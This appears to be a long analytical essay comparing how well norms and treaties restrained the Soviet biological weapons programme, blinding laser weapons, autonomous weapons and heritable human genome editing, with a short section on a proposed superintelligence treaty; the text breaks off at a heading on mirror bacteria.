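The Soviet documents on the decision are still secret, so Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructed it largely from interviews that he and Leitenberg held with former programme scientists. These scientists gave most of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Soviet biology was far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but several interviewees agreed that Ovchinnikov cared little about weapons for their own sake.

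His ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the older programme since the 1950s. Other officers thought that it had achieved little and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. The new genetics gave Smirnov a reason to keep it going.

Soviet officials also distrusted President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. A delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, and the health minister who led it complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told programme scientists that the Americans were still making germ weapons. American agencies had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, and after November 1969 a double agent passed on claims that an offensive programme was continuing in secret. Officials in Washington found out and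 stopped the operation in 1971. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the operation did not affect the Soviet decision. In their longer history, he and Zilinskas allowed that it may have strengthened an existing suspicion, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

Zilinskas lists six reasons for the leaders' decision to sign the ban and ignore it, including the good chance of keeping the programme secret, which was helped by the absence of inspectors. The treaty may even have made the weapons more attractive. If the Americans and Chinese did not know about them, they could not prepare a defence, and the Soviet Union would gain a large advantage from surprise. Secret weapons could not deter anyone, but the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads for deterrence.

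### Sverdlovsk, April 1979

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people east of Moscow. The wind carried them south over a neighbourhood of small houses and a ceramics factory. People began falling ill two days later, and at least 66 died over the following weeks. Smithson attributes the leak to a ventilation filter that workers had not replaced.

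The army did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that they might have saved more lives if they had known. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Posters warned people not to eat uninspected meat, police shot stray dogs, and guards at checkpoints burned meat coming into the city from the south. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

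Reports of the epidemic reached the Western press early in 1980, and American officials charged that the Soviet army had been mass-producing anthrax. The Soviet government kept to its explanation for more than a decade. In 1988 two Soviet doctors went to the United States and described 96 cases, 64 of them fatal, and attributed them all to eating bad meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues heard them and thought the account plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

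Meselson's team finally reached the city in 1992 and returned in 1993. Without the hospital records, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) explain in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, they started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They compared it with gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and the memories of relatives and survivors. Re-examined tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax in three of the 68, and the autopsy notes added one unidentified man, which gives the figure of 66. The team also identified 11 survivors.

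Next they worked out where the victims had been in the daytime during the first week of April. They knew where 66 of the 77 victims, including survivors, had lived and worked. Of these, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended reserve training at an army base inside it. Their classes had begun on 2 April and they went home each evening, so they must have inhaled the spores during the day that week.

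Weather records from the city's airport established the date. Of the days when the reservists were there, 2 April was the only one before the first people fell ill when the wind blew along the strip. It seldom blew that way again that month. Sheep and cattle also died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away. Bad meat would not have produced a straight line of cases downwind of a military laboratory, and the autopsies had already shown that the victims inhaled anthrax spores.

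Nobody had decided to use a weapon when these people died from ordinary peacetime work at a weapons facility. Only a norm against development or production covers such work.

Even a development norm might not have covered the leak, though. Officers at Compound 19 later maintained that they had been working on a better vaccine. Meselson and colleagues showed where the spores came from, but not what they were for. If the vaccine story had been true, the same missing filter could have killed the same people, yet the convention would have allowed the work because its general purpose criterion depends on whether work is hostile or peaceful, regardless of how dangerous it is.

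Sverdlovsk was the worst known accident in the programme but not the only one. Smithson traces a 1971 smallpox outbreak in the Kazakh town of Aralsk to an outdoor weapons test. In 1988 a scientist at a Biopreparat institute died after pricking himself with a contaminated needle.

### Defectors, denials and very few penalties

Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. Spies and satellites had not revealed its size. Pasechnik said it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated (FAS, notes on Biopreparat).

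In March 1990 the American and British governments privately asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. Over the next 16 months their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as 15 times. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied to President George Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and others that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991 and left convinced that their hosts were hiding offensive work, but the hosts insisted that the institutes' work was defensive.

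The denials continued until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992, under American pressure, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that an offensive programme had existed and had continued until March of that year. Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 epidemic, also acknowledged that military work had caused it. Alibek defected the same year and described the programme in much more detail.

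Almost nobody was punished for the programme. Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American visitors into its military biological laboratories. Its negotiators then dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996, and outsiders have never examined the three main laboratories. The United States and the European Union paid to convert many of the civilian sites to peaceful work, which at least gave them access and some assurance about what happened there. Western governments probably had little desire to punish anyone. In 1990 they needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification, and later they were more worried about unemployed weapons scientists looking for work abroad.

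Russia has since taken back the admission. Its official position since Vladimir Putin came to power is that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

### Accusations that nobody can settle

Iraq's programme shows that inspectors can find biological weapons work if they have enough power. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War. Its programme dated from the 1970s and gained momentum in the 1980s, when a professor, Nassir al-Hindawi, sent the government a proposal for new weapons. Here too, a scientist seems to have won over leaders who wanted military power. After the war, UN inspectors searched for the programme among Iraq's civilian laboratories and factories. They noticed that Iraq had imported far more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In the summer of 1995, Iraq admitted making biological agents. Saddam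 Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the work, defected that August, and Iraq then admitted putting the agents into weapons.

Smithson argues that this disproves the common belief that biological inspections can't work. It does show that inspectors can expose a production programme, but these inspectors had the authority of a ceasefire imposed on a defeated country and still took four years. Iraq then struggled to convince others that it had stopped. The United States invaded in 2003, partly over suspected biological weapons, and its investigators found no stockpiles.

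The United States, which gave up its biological weapons first, has also come under suspicion. NTI's *United States Biological Overview* accepts that the country has had no offensive programme since 1969 but notes that its biodefence work has at times been controversial. The main controversy began in September 2001, when the New York Times disclosed several secret projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to test whether terrorists could do the same. Defence officials also planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported making. Officials described all of this work as defensive, and it may well have been. But American analysts would hardly have accepted the same explanation for a secret bomblet test in Russia, and only weeks before the disclosure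 the United States had rejected the protocol that would have allowed inspections.

Russia has exploited the same ambiguity. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it accused Ukraine and the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American money. Both governments replied that the money was for public health and safer storage of dangerous germs. Russia called a special meeting of the convention's parties that September, which reached no agreement, and then became the first state to take a formal complaint to the Security Council. Only China joined it in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia had persuaded very few governments, but because there had been no neutral investigation, it could keep repeating the accusation.

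In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, released material that her office said showed long-standing American funding for more than 120 laboratories (RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*). A week later a Russian general, Aleksei Rtishchev, called the documents further proof that Ukraine had broken the convention, according to the state news service Vesti. The fact-checker Raymond (2026) rejected the biolab claims in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*. Paying for a laboratory that studies dangerous germs doesn't by itself breach the convention, and a list of grants doesn't show what the work was for.

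### Did the norm fail?

There is a strong case that the ban failed. The Soviet Union had helped to draft it, but employed tens of thousands of people to break it for about 17 years after it took effect. In 1969 the CIA judged that Soviet commanders were sceptical of biological weapons, and Western agencies kept underestimating the programme until a defector corrected them. Even 66 deaths in a large city did not settle whether the Soviet Union was breaking the ban while its government controlled the evidence. The violation brought few penalties, and Leitenberg writes that nobody outside Russia knows when the programme ended, or whether it fully did.

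The argument that the ban partly succeeded rests on how hard the Soviet government worked to hide its programme. Zilinskas reports that it classified the biological programme more highly than its nuclear weapons because the biological programme was illegal. It used cover businesses and closed towns, and kept scientists from comparing notes. Some of this secrecy would have existed without the ban, since the military wanted surprise. The embarrassment also predated the convention. Voroshilov's colleagues thought his 1938 boast was a gross indiscretion, although the weapons were lawful then. Still, no Soviet leader after 1975 tried to defend the programme openly.

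Concealment is a much better outcome for a norm against use than for a norm against development. If a taboo on use leads a government to hide its weapons and never use them, the taboo has mostly succeeded. The Biological Weapons Convention was meant to stop governments from making the weapons at all, so by the time the Soviet Union was hiding them, it had already broken the convention and exposed people living nearby to accidents.

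The norm looks somewhat more effective when judged by the number of programmes elsewhere. Public sources suggest that 23 states had, probably had or possibly had a biological weapons programme at some time between 1915 and 2015. Most of these programmes were small and crude, and many were short-lived. Briefing slides from the US National Defense University's Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021) mention no public reports of any country maintaining a large programme.

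Governments with access to secret intelligence give a less reassuring account. The latest American assessment to hand is the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). In it, according to The Washington Times (2025), officials warned that research in Russia, North Korea and Iran raised concerns about compliance, and that China's military was continuing biological and toxin research with possible military uses. The same report repeats earlier American assessments that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. All four governments deny breaking the convention, and China says it has never had an active programme. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* records both China's claim and American allegations to the contrary.

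The timing makes it hard to credit the convention with the low number of programmes. There were no active programmes in 1920, before any general treaty banned germ warfare, and possibly as many as eight in 1990, 15 years after the convention took effect. The later decline followed the collapse of the Soviet Union and the defeat of Iraq. Many governments may also have decided, as Nixon did, that the weapons were of little military use. The norm probably made that decision easier to take and harder to reverse, but it did not stop the Soviet leaders, who wanted the weapons.

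## Blinding laser weapons: a ban on use agreed before deployment

In October 1995 governments agreed not to use blinding lasers. The agreement did not cover development, yet the most advanced American programme stopped anyway. The Soviet Union, by contrast, went on developing biological weapons after a treaty had forbidden it. Blinding lasers already existed as prototypes in 1995, and the ban is narrower than people tend to assume, although campaigners often cite it as proof that governments can stop a weapon before it exists.

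Haystead (1997) explained in *Optical warfare* that the eye concentrates a beam about 100,000-fold on its way to the retina, so a laser too weak to harm skin can destroy the centre of a person's vision. The most common type of blinding laser weapon emits near-infrared light that is almost invisible, and goggles block only the wavelengths their makers planned for.

### Two verbs

The ban is the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) makes it illegal "to employ" laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Parties also "shall not transfer such weapons" to anyone. The article prohibits nothing else, so a government could design, test,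 build and stockpile blinding lasers without breaching it.

The negotiators knew about this gap. A January 1995 draft had "produce and" in square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed wording, and did not mention development. Doswald-Beck (1996), who followed the talks as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives an inside account in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Ten states wanted to ban production. Four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the chairman had similar doubts. Austria secured a ban on transfer by arguing that a party could otherwise supply the weapon to a non-party that might use it. The conference left production and stockpiling for later meetings, which have not banned either.

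The ICRC had wanted a simpler rule, that "blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the concern should be for the potential victims. In the end states promised to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, and Article 3 exempts blinding that is a side effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment.

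Article 1 also covers only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. A laser aimed at a soldier's binoculars blinds the soldier without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call the blinding a side effect. That seems right, but a manufacturer could still claim that a weapon built to blind people through binoculars was never designed to blind unenhanced vision.

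The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, and a United Nations treaty record lists 109 parties.

### From science fiction to the arms fair

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. When it tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. One compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban kept saying that it was better to be blinded than killed. Doswald-Beck found that many officials accepted limits on harming civilians but were reluctant to limit what an army could do to enemy soldiers in battle.

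In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover. The comparison let campaigners draw on the existing stigma against gas weapons. Medical associations, veterans' groups and organisations for the blind joined the campaign.

Two products nearly ready for sale also helped bring about the ban. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco took a "Portable Laser Disturber" to an arms fair in South-East Asia, and its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major application. The US Army, meanwhile, was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted on an M-16 rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products ended the indifference of many governments, which had assumed such weapons were far in the future.

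Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons*, published in May 1995, identified ten American programmes, most of them unknown to the public and to most of Congress. In January, the United States had been the only government to oppose a protocol outright, and its military lawyers held that deliberately blinding soldiers was lawful. After the report came out, the Pentagon reviewed its policy. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban.

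The Pentagon then changed its position within weeks. On 31 August the army signed a contract for 50 LCMS prototypes. The next day Perry prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and backed negotiations for a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) welcomed the change but complained that the wording seemed crafted to protect every existing programme, because the Pentagon described the LCMS as a weapon against optical devices. But on 5 October the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the LCMS. The conference in Vienna adopted the protocol eight days later.

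### Why work stopped without a ban on it

The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS before the protocol had been adopted, so the protocol can't have ended it. In announcing the cancellation, the Pentagon spoke of "swearing off the development and use" of lasers intended to blind. This went further than the treaty that diplomats were finishing in Vienna, and further than Perry's statement of 1 September. So the United States chose to give up developing these weapons, under pressure from a campaign that was mostly about use.

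It is less clear how much disgust at the weapon contributed. An army manager, John Gresham, told Haystead that the LCMS was never meant for use against people, but "came under scrutiny by anti-laser-weapons groups and was cancelled". The Pentagon's spokesman said at the time that the weapon was of little real value and its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. Both explanations could be true. The army had already spent $23 million on the LCMS and had just ordered more, so its weight alone had not been enough to stop it.

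A ban on use can discourage development by making a weapon harder to sell, particularly if it also bans transfer. If China joined, Norinco could no longer expect to export its laser to any country, and Doswald-Beck saw signs that the company had withdrawn it from the market. A ban on use also stops an army from writing doctrine, the instructions on when and how to use a weapon. Without doctrine, nobody trains with the weapon, and few commanders will ask for more of it. The US Army admitted in April 1995 that it had not yet developed tactics or doctrine for the LCMS. Earlier that year, American marines had taken another laser, the Saber 203, to Somalia, where senior officials stopped them from using it, reportedly for "humane reasons".

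A ban on use may also discourage development through its effect on careers, since an officer or engineer has little to gain from spending years on a device that nobody is allowed to fire. There is no direct evidence that this deterred anyone from working on blinding lasers, but by 1997 the people running the surviving American programmes were keen to describe them as something other than blinding-laser programmes.

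Human Rights Watch and Haystead followed several of these programmes after the change in policy:

| Programme | Position by mid-1995 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| LCMS, mounted on a rifle | Army about to buy 50 prototypes, out of about 2,500 it wanted | Cancelled in October 1995; its detection technology went into a new system, TLOS |
| Saber 203, a portable laser | Taken to Somalia but not used | Reportedly reworked as a dazzler |
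| Stingray, mounted on an armoured vehicle | Two prototypes sent to the 1991 Gulf War but not used | By 1997, units used it only to detect enemy optics, and it had no production funding |
| Coronet Prince, carried by aircraft | Flight tests over since 1989, but contractors still marketing it | Its results went to secret air force programmes |

The same contractor built TLOS, which searches for reflections from enemy sights. Its project leader said there were no plans to make it a weapon. Human Rights Watch (1998) nevertheless listed it among blinding weapons that the military seemed to be turning into dazzlers, lasers meant to overwhelm a person's sight only briefly. The organisation had also obtained a 1996 American intelligence report that said Russia led the world in developing blinding lasers.

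The campaign therefore stopped a weapon that was close to production, and probably removed most of the incentive to build others like it. It didn't stop research on the underlying technology, and nobody has the right to inspect laboratories to see how far that research has gone. Myron Wolbarsht, an eye specialist at Duke University, had no doubt in 1997 that someone was still developing lasers for use against people, because existing devices were so easy to adapt.

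### What militaries kept

Armies gave up very little by accepting the ban. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on these lasers without fully fielding any system. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on them and concluded that they would add only marginally to the power of a modern army. An earlier program to develop a laser for tanks and helicopters had ended in 1983 because the laser was too heavy.

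Militaries also kept every laser they relied on, including those that measure distances and guide bombs. They are still allowed to destroy equipment with lasers, which has become much more practical since the ban was agreed. International Business Times' *The Is U.S. Using Lasers As Part Of Its Air Defense* (2026) reported in August that the US military had used lasers three times to bring down drug cartels' drones near the Texas border.

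Dazzlers remain lawful if their designers do not intend permanent blindness, and American forces used them in Iraq. But a laser strong enough to dazzle someone far away will blind a person standing closer. Wolbarsht thought that trying to dazzle someone in daylight would almost inevitably blind them, because it takes much more light to overwhelm the eye.

The law also permits soldiers to kill an enemy with a laser, but not to use one designed to blind. The ICRC defended this distinction by saying that blindness leaves people almost totally dependent on others. A writer for Just Security found this answer unimpressive and insulting to disabled people. The distinction is easier to understand as a political bargain, since armies wanted to keep powerful lasers for other purposes and had little interest in blinding ones.

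### Has anyone used one?

Campaigners usually say that nobody has used blinding lasers in war. That may be true of wars since 1995, but there are claims of earlier use. Britain put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on some of its warships in the early 1980s, and Doswald-Beck calls it the only blinding laser that anyone had deployed. Haystead repeated reports, none with firm proof, that the sight may have contributed to the loss of three Argentine aircraft in the Falklands War, and that Vietnamese, Soviet and Iraqi forces had used lasers against people. American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq War.

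More recent accusations have mostly concerned dazzling. In 2018 the Pentagon said that Chinese lasers near Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coastguard ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew with a laser near a disputed reef. China rejected both accounts. If they are accurate, pointing lasers at people's eyes has not become unthinkable. But neither incident took place in a war or involved permanent blindness, so they don't show that anyone broke the protocol.

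### A poor precedent for autonomous weapons?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each time, want governments to repeat the success of the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The legal scholar Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, thinks the laser ban is a bad model. She accepts that it is by far the most successful ban on a new weapon, and said in 2015 that no party had ever violated it, but she attributes its success to features that autonomous weapons lack.

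Crootof combined her own historical study with one by Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to work. For instance, it helps if the weapon is ineffective or has substitutes, if armies have not already adopted it, if the ban is clear and narrow, and if others can spot violations. Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and a dazzler could often do the same job. She finds that only one of the twelve, pressure from civil society, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies already use some of these weapons, the weapons can react faster than any human, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

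Crootof was responding to *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic. The memorandum concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but treats this as a reason to ban autonomous weapons sooner. Crootof objects that this argument ignores how the difference affects states' willingness to give the weapons up. Her position is stronger, because a greater danger makes a ban more desirable but no easier to get.

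The memorandum's argument about proliferation is better. The ICRC had warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts predicted that rich countries would have at most 20 or 30 years before everyone had them. Human Rights Watch believes this helped persuade advanced militaries that they would be safer if nobody had the weapon. Cheap autonomous weapons could spread in the same way, so even a country that leads in the technology might prefer a ban. The memorandum also points out that the 1995 ban did not hold back useful lasers, such as those surgeons use to correct eyesight.

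Events so far support Crootof's view. The parties to the same convention met in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported wide support for binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the two countries then weakened the text. Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", and the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal force. Løvold blames the consensus rule, which gives every state a veto. But supporters of the laser ban also expected to need consensus in 1995, and they got it once the United States had decided that it could do without the weapon.

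### A precedent for superintelligence?

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites the laser protocol as precedent for "preventing the development of dangerous new technology" and quotes Article 1 of the protocol in full.

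The article does not support that description, because it leaves states free to develop the weapon. Scher and colleagues partly admit this, adding that the wording is not meant to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. The protocol is a precedent for acting before a weapon has spread. The Biological Weapons Convention is a much closer precedent for explicitly banning development, though the Soviet programme makes it a less encouraging example.

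Scher and colleagues could fairly reply that the history supports them better than the treaty's text does, because work on the LCMS did stop. But it stopped largely because a blinding laser is worth little to an army that is not allowed to fire it. A company can profit from a more capable AI system without using it as a weapon, so a ban on hostile use would leave most of the incentive to build it in place. The cases also differ in how much secret work matters. A hidden prototype of a blinding laser threatens very few people while it stays in the laboratory, whereas Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be allowed to create superintelligence even once.

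## Heritable genome editing and mirror bacteria: scientists' norms against making something

A ban on use can prevent the harm from blinding lasers, but not the harm from creating a child with an edited genome, or a mirror bacterium that could spread as soon as it escaped from a laboratory. People fear the creation of either one, whatever its makers intend to do afterwards. Scientists, rather than armies, have to hold back, and most of the pressure on them has come from other scientists. One researcher has broken the norm against creating children with edited genomes. Nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium, and some scientists who were working towards one have stopped.

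### Editing that children inherit

Genome editing means changing DNA at chosen places in a living cell. The best-known tool, CRISPR, finds a particular stretch of DNA and cuts it. Scientists then try to steer the cell's repair of the cut to make the change they want. Doctors already use CRISPR on somatic cells, such as blood or liver cells, whose DNA patients do not pass on to their children. American regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023.

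Editing an early embryo can change every cell of the future body, including its eggs or sperm. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) distinguishes germline editing, which alters eggs, sperm or early embryos in the laboratory, from heritable editing, which begins only when someone transfers an edited embryo to a uterus to start a pregnancy. The scientists' norm is mainly against that transfer. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it allows research, but its boundary is much easier to see because the transfer is a specific procedure that a doctor performs on a particular day.

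The main safety objection is that nobody can fully check an edited embryo. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and occasionally a whole chromosome goes missing. CRISPR also often edits only some of an embryo's cells, which produces a mosaic. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and these may look fine when the rest are not. The child could then pass any mistake on to later generations.

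### Broad agreement, patchy law

In 2015 a team led by Huang Junjiu at Sun Yat-sen University in China became the first to edit human embryos. The team used embryos that hospitals had discarded because they could not develop. Zou and colleagues recount that *Nature* and *Science* both rejected the paper before another journal published it. Some Western scientists thought that even an experiment on such embryos went too far, and one group responded with an article titled "Don't edit the human germ line". The Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong defended the experiment as basic research, and the Harvard biologist George Daley pointed out that it had kept to the usual 14-day limit on embryo research.

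There was much less disagreement about starting pregnancies with edited embryos. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 wanted laboratory research to continue but opposed heritable editing until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was a consensus in favour of it. A 2017 report from the American national academies was more permissive than most, and suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for certain serious diseases, under strict oversight. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a survey of statements by professional bodies, found that most opposed heritable editing for the time being.

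The law was less consistent. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites a survey of 39 countries in which 25 had banned heritable editing by legislation. China was one of four that relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce. Its 2003 guidelines ruled out clinical trials of heritable editing but set no specific punishment. In the United States, Congress has for about a decade attached a rider to each year's spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial with edited embryos. The rider works as a ban because nobody may run such a trial without the agency's approval.

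### He Jiankui

On 25 November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV to enter cells, because the girls' father carried the virus. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, specialists immediately objected that doctors could already stop a father from passing HIV to his children. The girls therefore bore the risks of the experiment for very little benefit.

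Criticism was almost universal, and more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a joint statement. A second international summit was about to open in Hong Kong. Its organisers declared that the risks were too great to permit clinical trials, but added that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. They condemned this experiment but expected that somebody might eventually do it properly.

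Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had deliberately evaded supervision and used forged ethical review papers to recruit eight couples. According to their findings, which *Making sense of it all* quotes, his team also sent other people to take blood tests in the couples' place, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two embryologists who had worked with him, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, received lighter sentences. All three pleaded guilty, according to *Human genome editing*. The charge was practising medicine illegally, because China had no specific crime of heritable editing.

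The forgeries suggest that He Jiankui knew others would stop him if they found out. The norm worked to that extent, as it did when Soviet officials hid their germ laboratories. But colleagues could condemn the experiment only after it had produced children. A norm among peers depends on someone reporting the work early. Some scientists had been in contact with He before the announcement, and *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* notes it is still unclear how much support they gave him.

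### "Currently not permitted"

After the scandal, China added an article on embryo and genome research to its Civil Code in May 2020, and that December it made implanting edited embryos a crime. A 2020 survey of 96 countries found that 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. In a 2019 *Nature* article, several prominent scientists, including CRISPR editing co-inventor Emmanuelle Charpentier, called for a moratorium on heritable editing but supported laboratory research on embryos.

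At the same time, some professional guidance became less absolute. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". China's 2024 ethical guidelines call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible at present, but they also list conditions for considering it later, such as proven safety and a broad social consensus. South Africa also published guidelines in 2024, which Zou and colleagues found more encouraging than those of other countries.

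Many scientists could accept this norm because it did not require them to reject heritable editing for ever. Their main argument was that the technique was unsafe and society had not agreed to it. Every technical improvement therefore weakens the case for the norm, which depends more on error rates than a full taboo would.

### The companies

By 2025 several American startups were openly working towards gene-edited babies. Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that one, Bootstrap Bio, was raising money in California. Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur in New York, founded Manhattan Genomics, first called Manhattan Project, and told NPR (2025) that it would work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* reported that a third, Preventive,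 said it would study whether editing could safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, invested in Preventive.

Two of the three soon closed. In a 2026 article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group critical of embryo editing, WIRED blamed money problems and internal conflict. Tie then started another company, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company was using cells in New York to test its method of repairing faulty genes.

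Meanwhile the technique has improved. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost an entire chromosome. For a study released in June 2026, the group tried base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA by nicking one strand instead of cutting both. Zimmer (2026) reports that the group changed two genes, sometimes both in the same embryo, and found none of the extensive damage they had seen before. Some embryos were still mosaics, and Egli said nobody was about to use the method in clinics. The geneticist Fyodor Urnov, who was not involved, accused the team of giving "baby improvers" a how-to manual.

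It is less clear that the medical benefits will come soon, or even be large. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders put the number of such births in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year, though a 2020 report by the American and British academies suggested there might be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, because of sickle cell disease.

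Some enthusiasts openly favour using germline editing for enhancement, a conclusion that the companies mostly avoid in public. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry showed a slide describing germline modification as "Only for Enhancement", and told the audience that most of them wanted smarter babies. One of the organisers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, told Undark that he hoped a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of surviving artificial intelligence. Many geneticists doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on a very large number of genes, but people who believe it could may well act on that belief.

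Within seven years of He Jiankui's announcement, which led to his imprisonment, entrepreneurs were publicly pursuing the same goal and finding investors. One reason may be that much of his disgrace came from how he had done it. A company can distance itself from his forged papers and secrecy by promising openness and ethical review. Entrepreneurs also depend less than professors on journals, grants and the good opinion of colleagues.

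The stigma has not disappeared. In a 2026 article, which the Center for Genetics and Society also reproduced, a journalist described hearing from scientists who secretly favour embryo editing but are mostly too timid to say so. Their timidity shows that the norm still restrains people, but also that public statements may overstate how many scientists believe in it. None of these companies has announced a pregnancy. Stigma may have made it harder for the two failed startups to raise money, but there is no direct evidence of this.

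Public support for the norm is uncertain. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. People apparently objected more to the research than to the treatment that would depend on it. Sam Riedijk, a Dutch psychologist who runs public discussions of the subject, warns that the wording of such questions can affect the answers.

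### The warning about mirror bacteria

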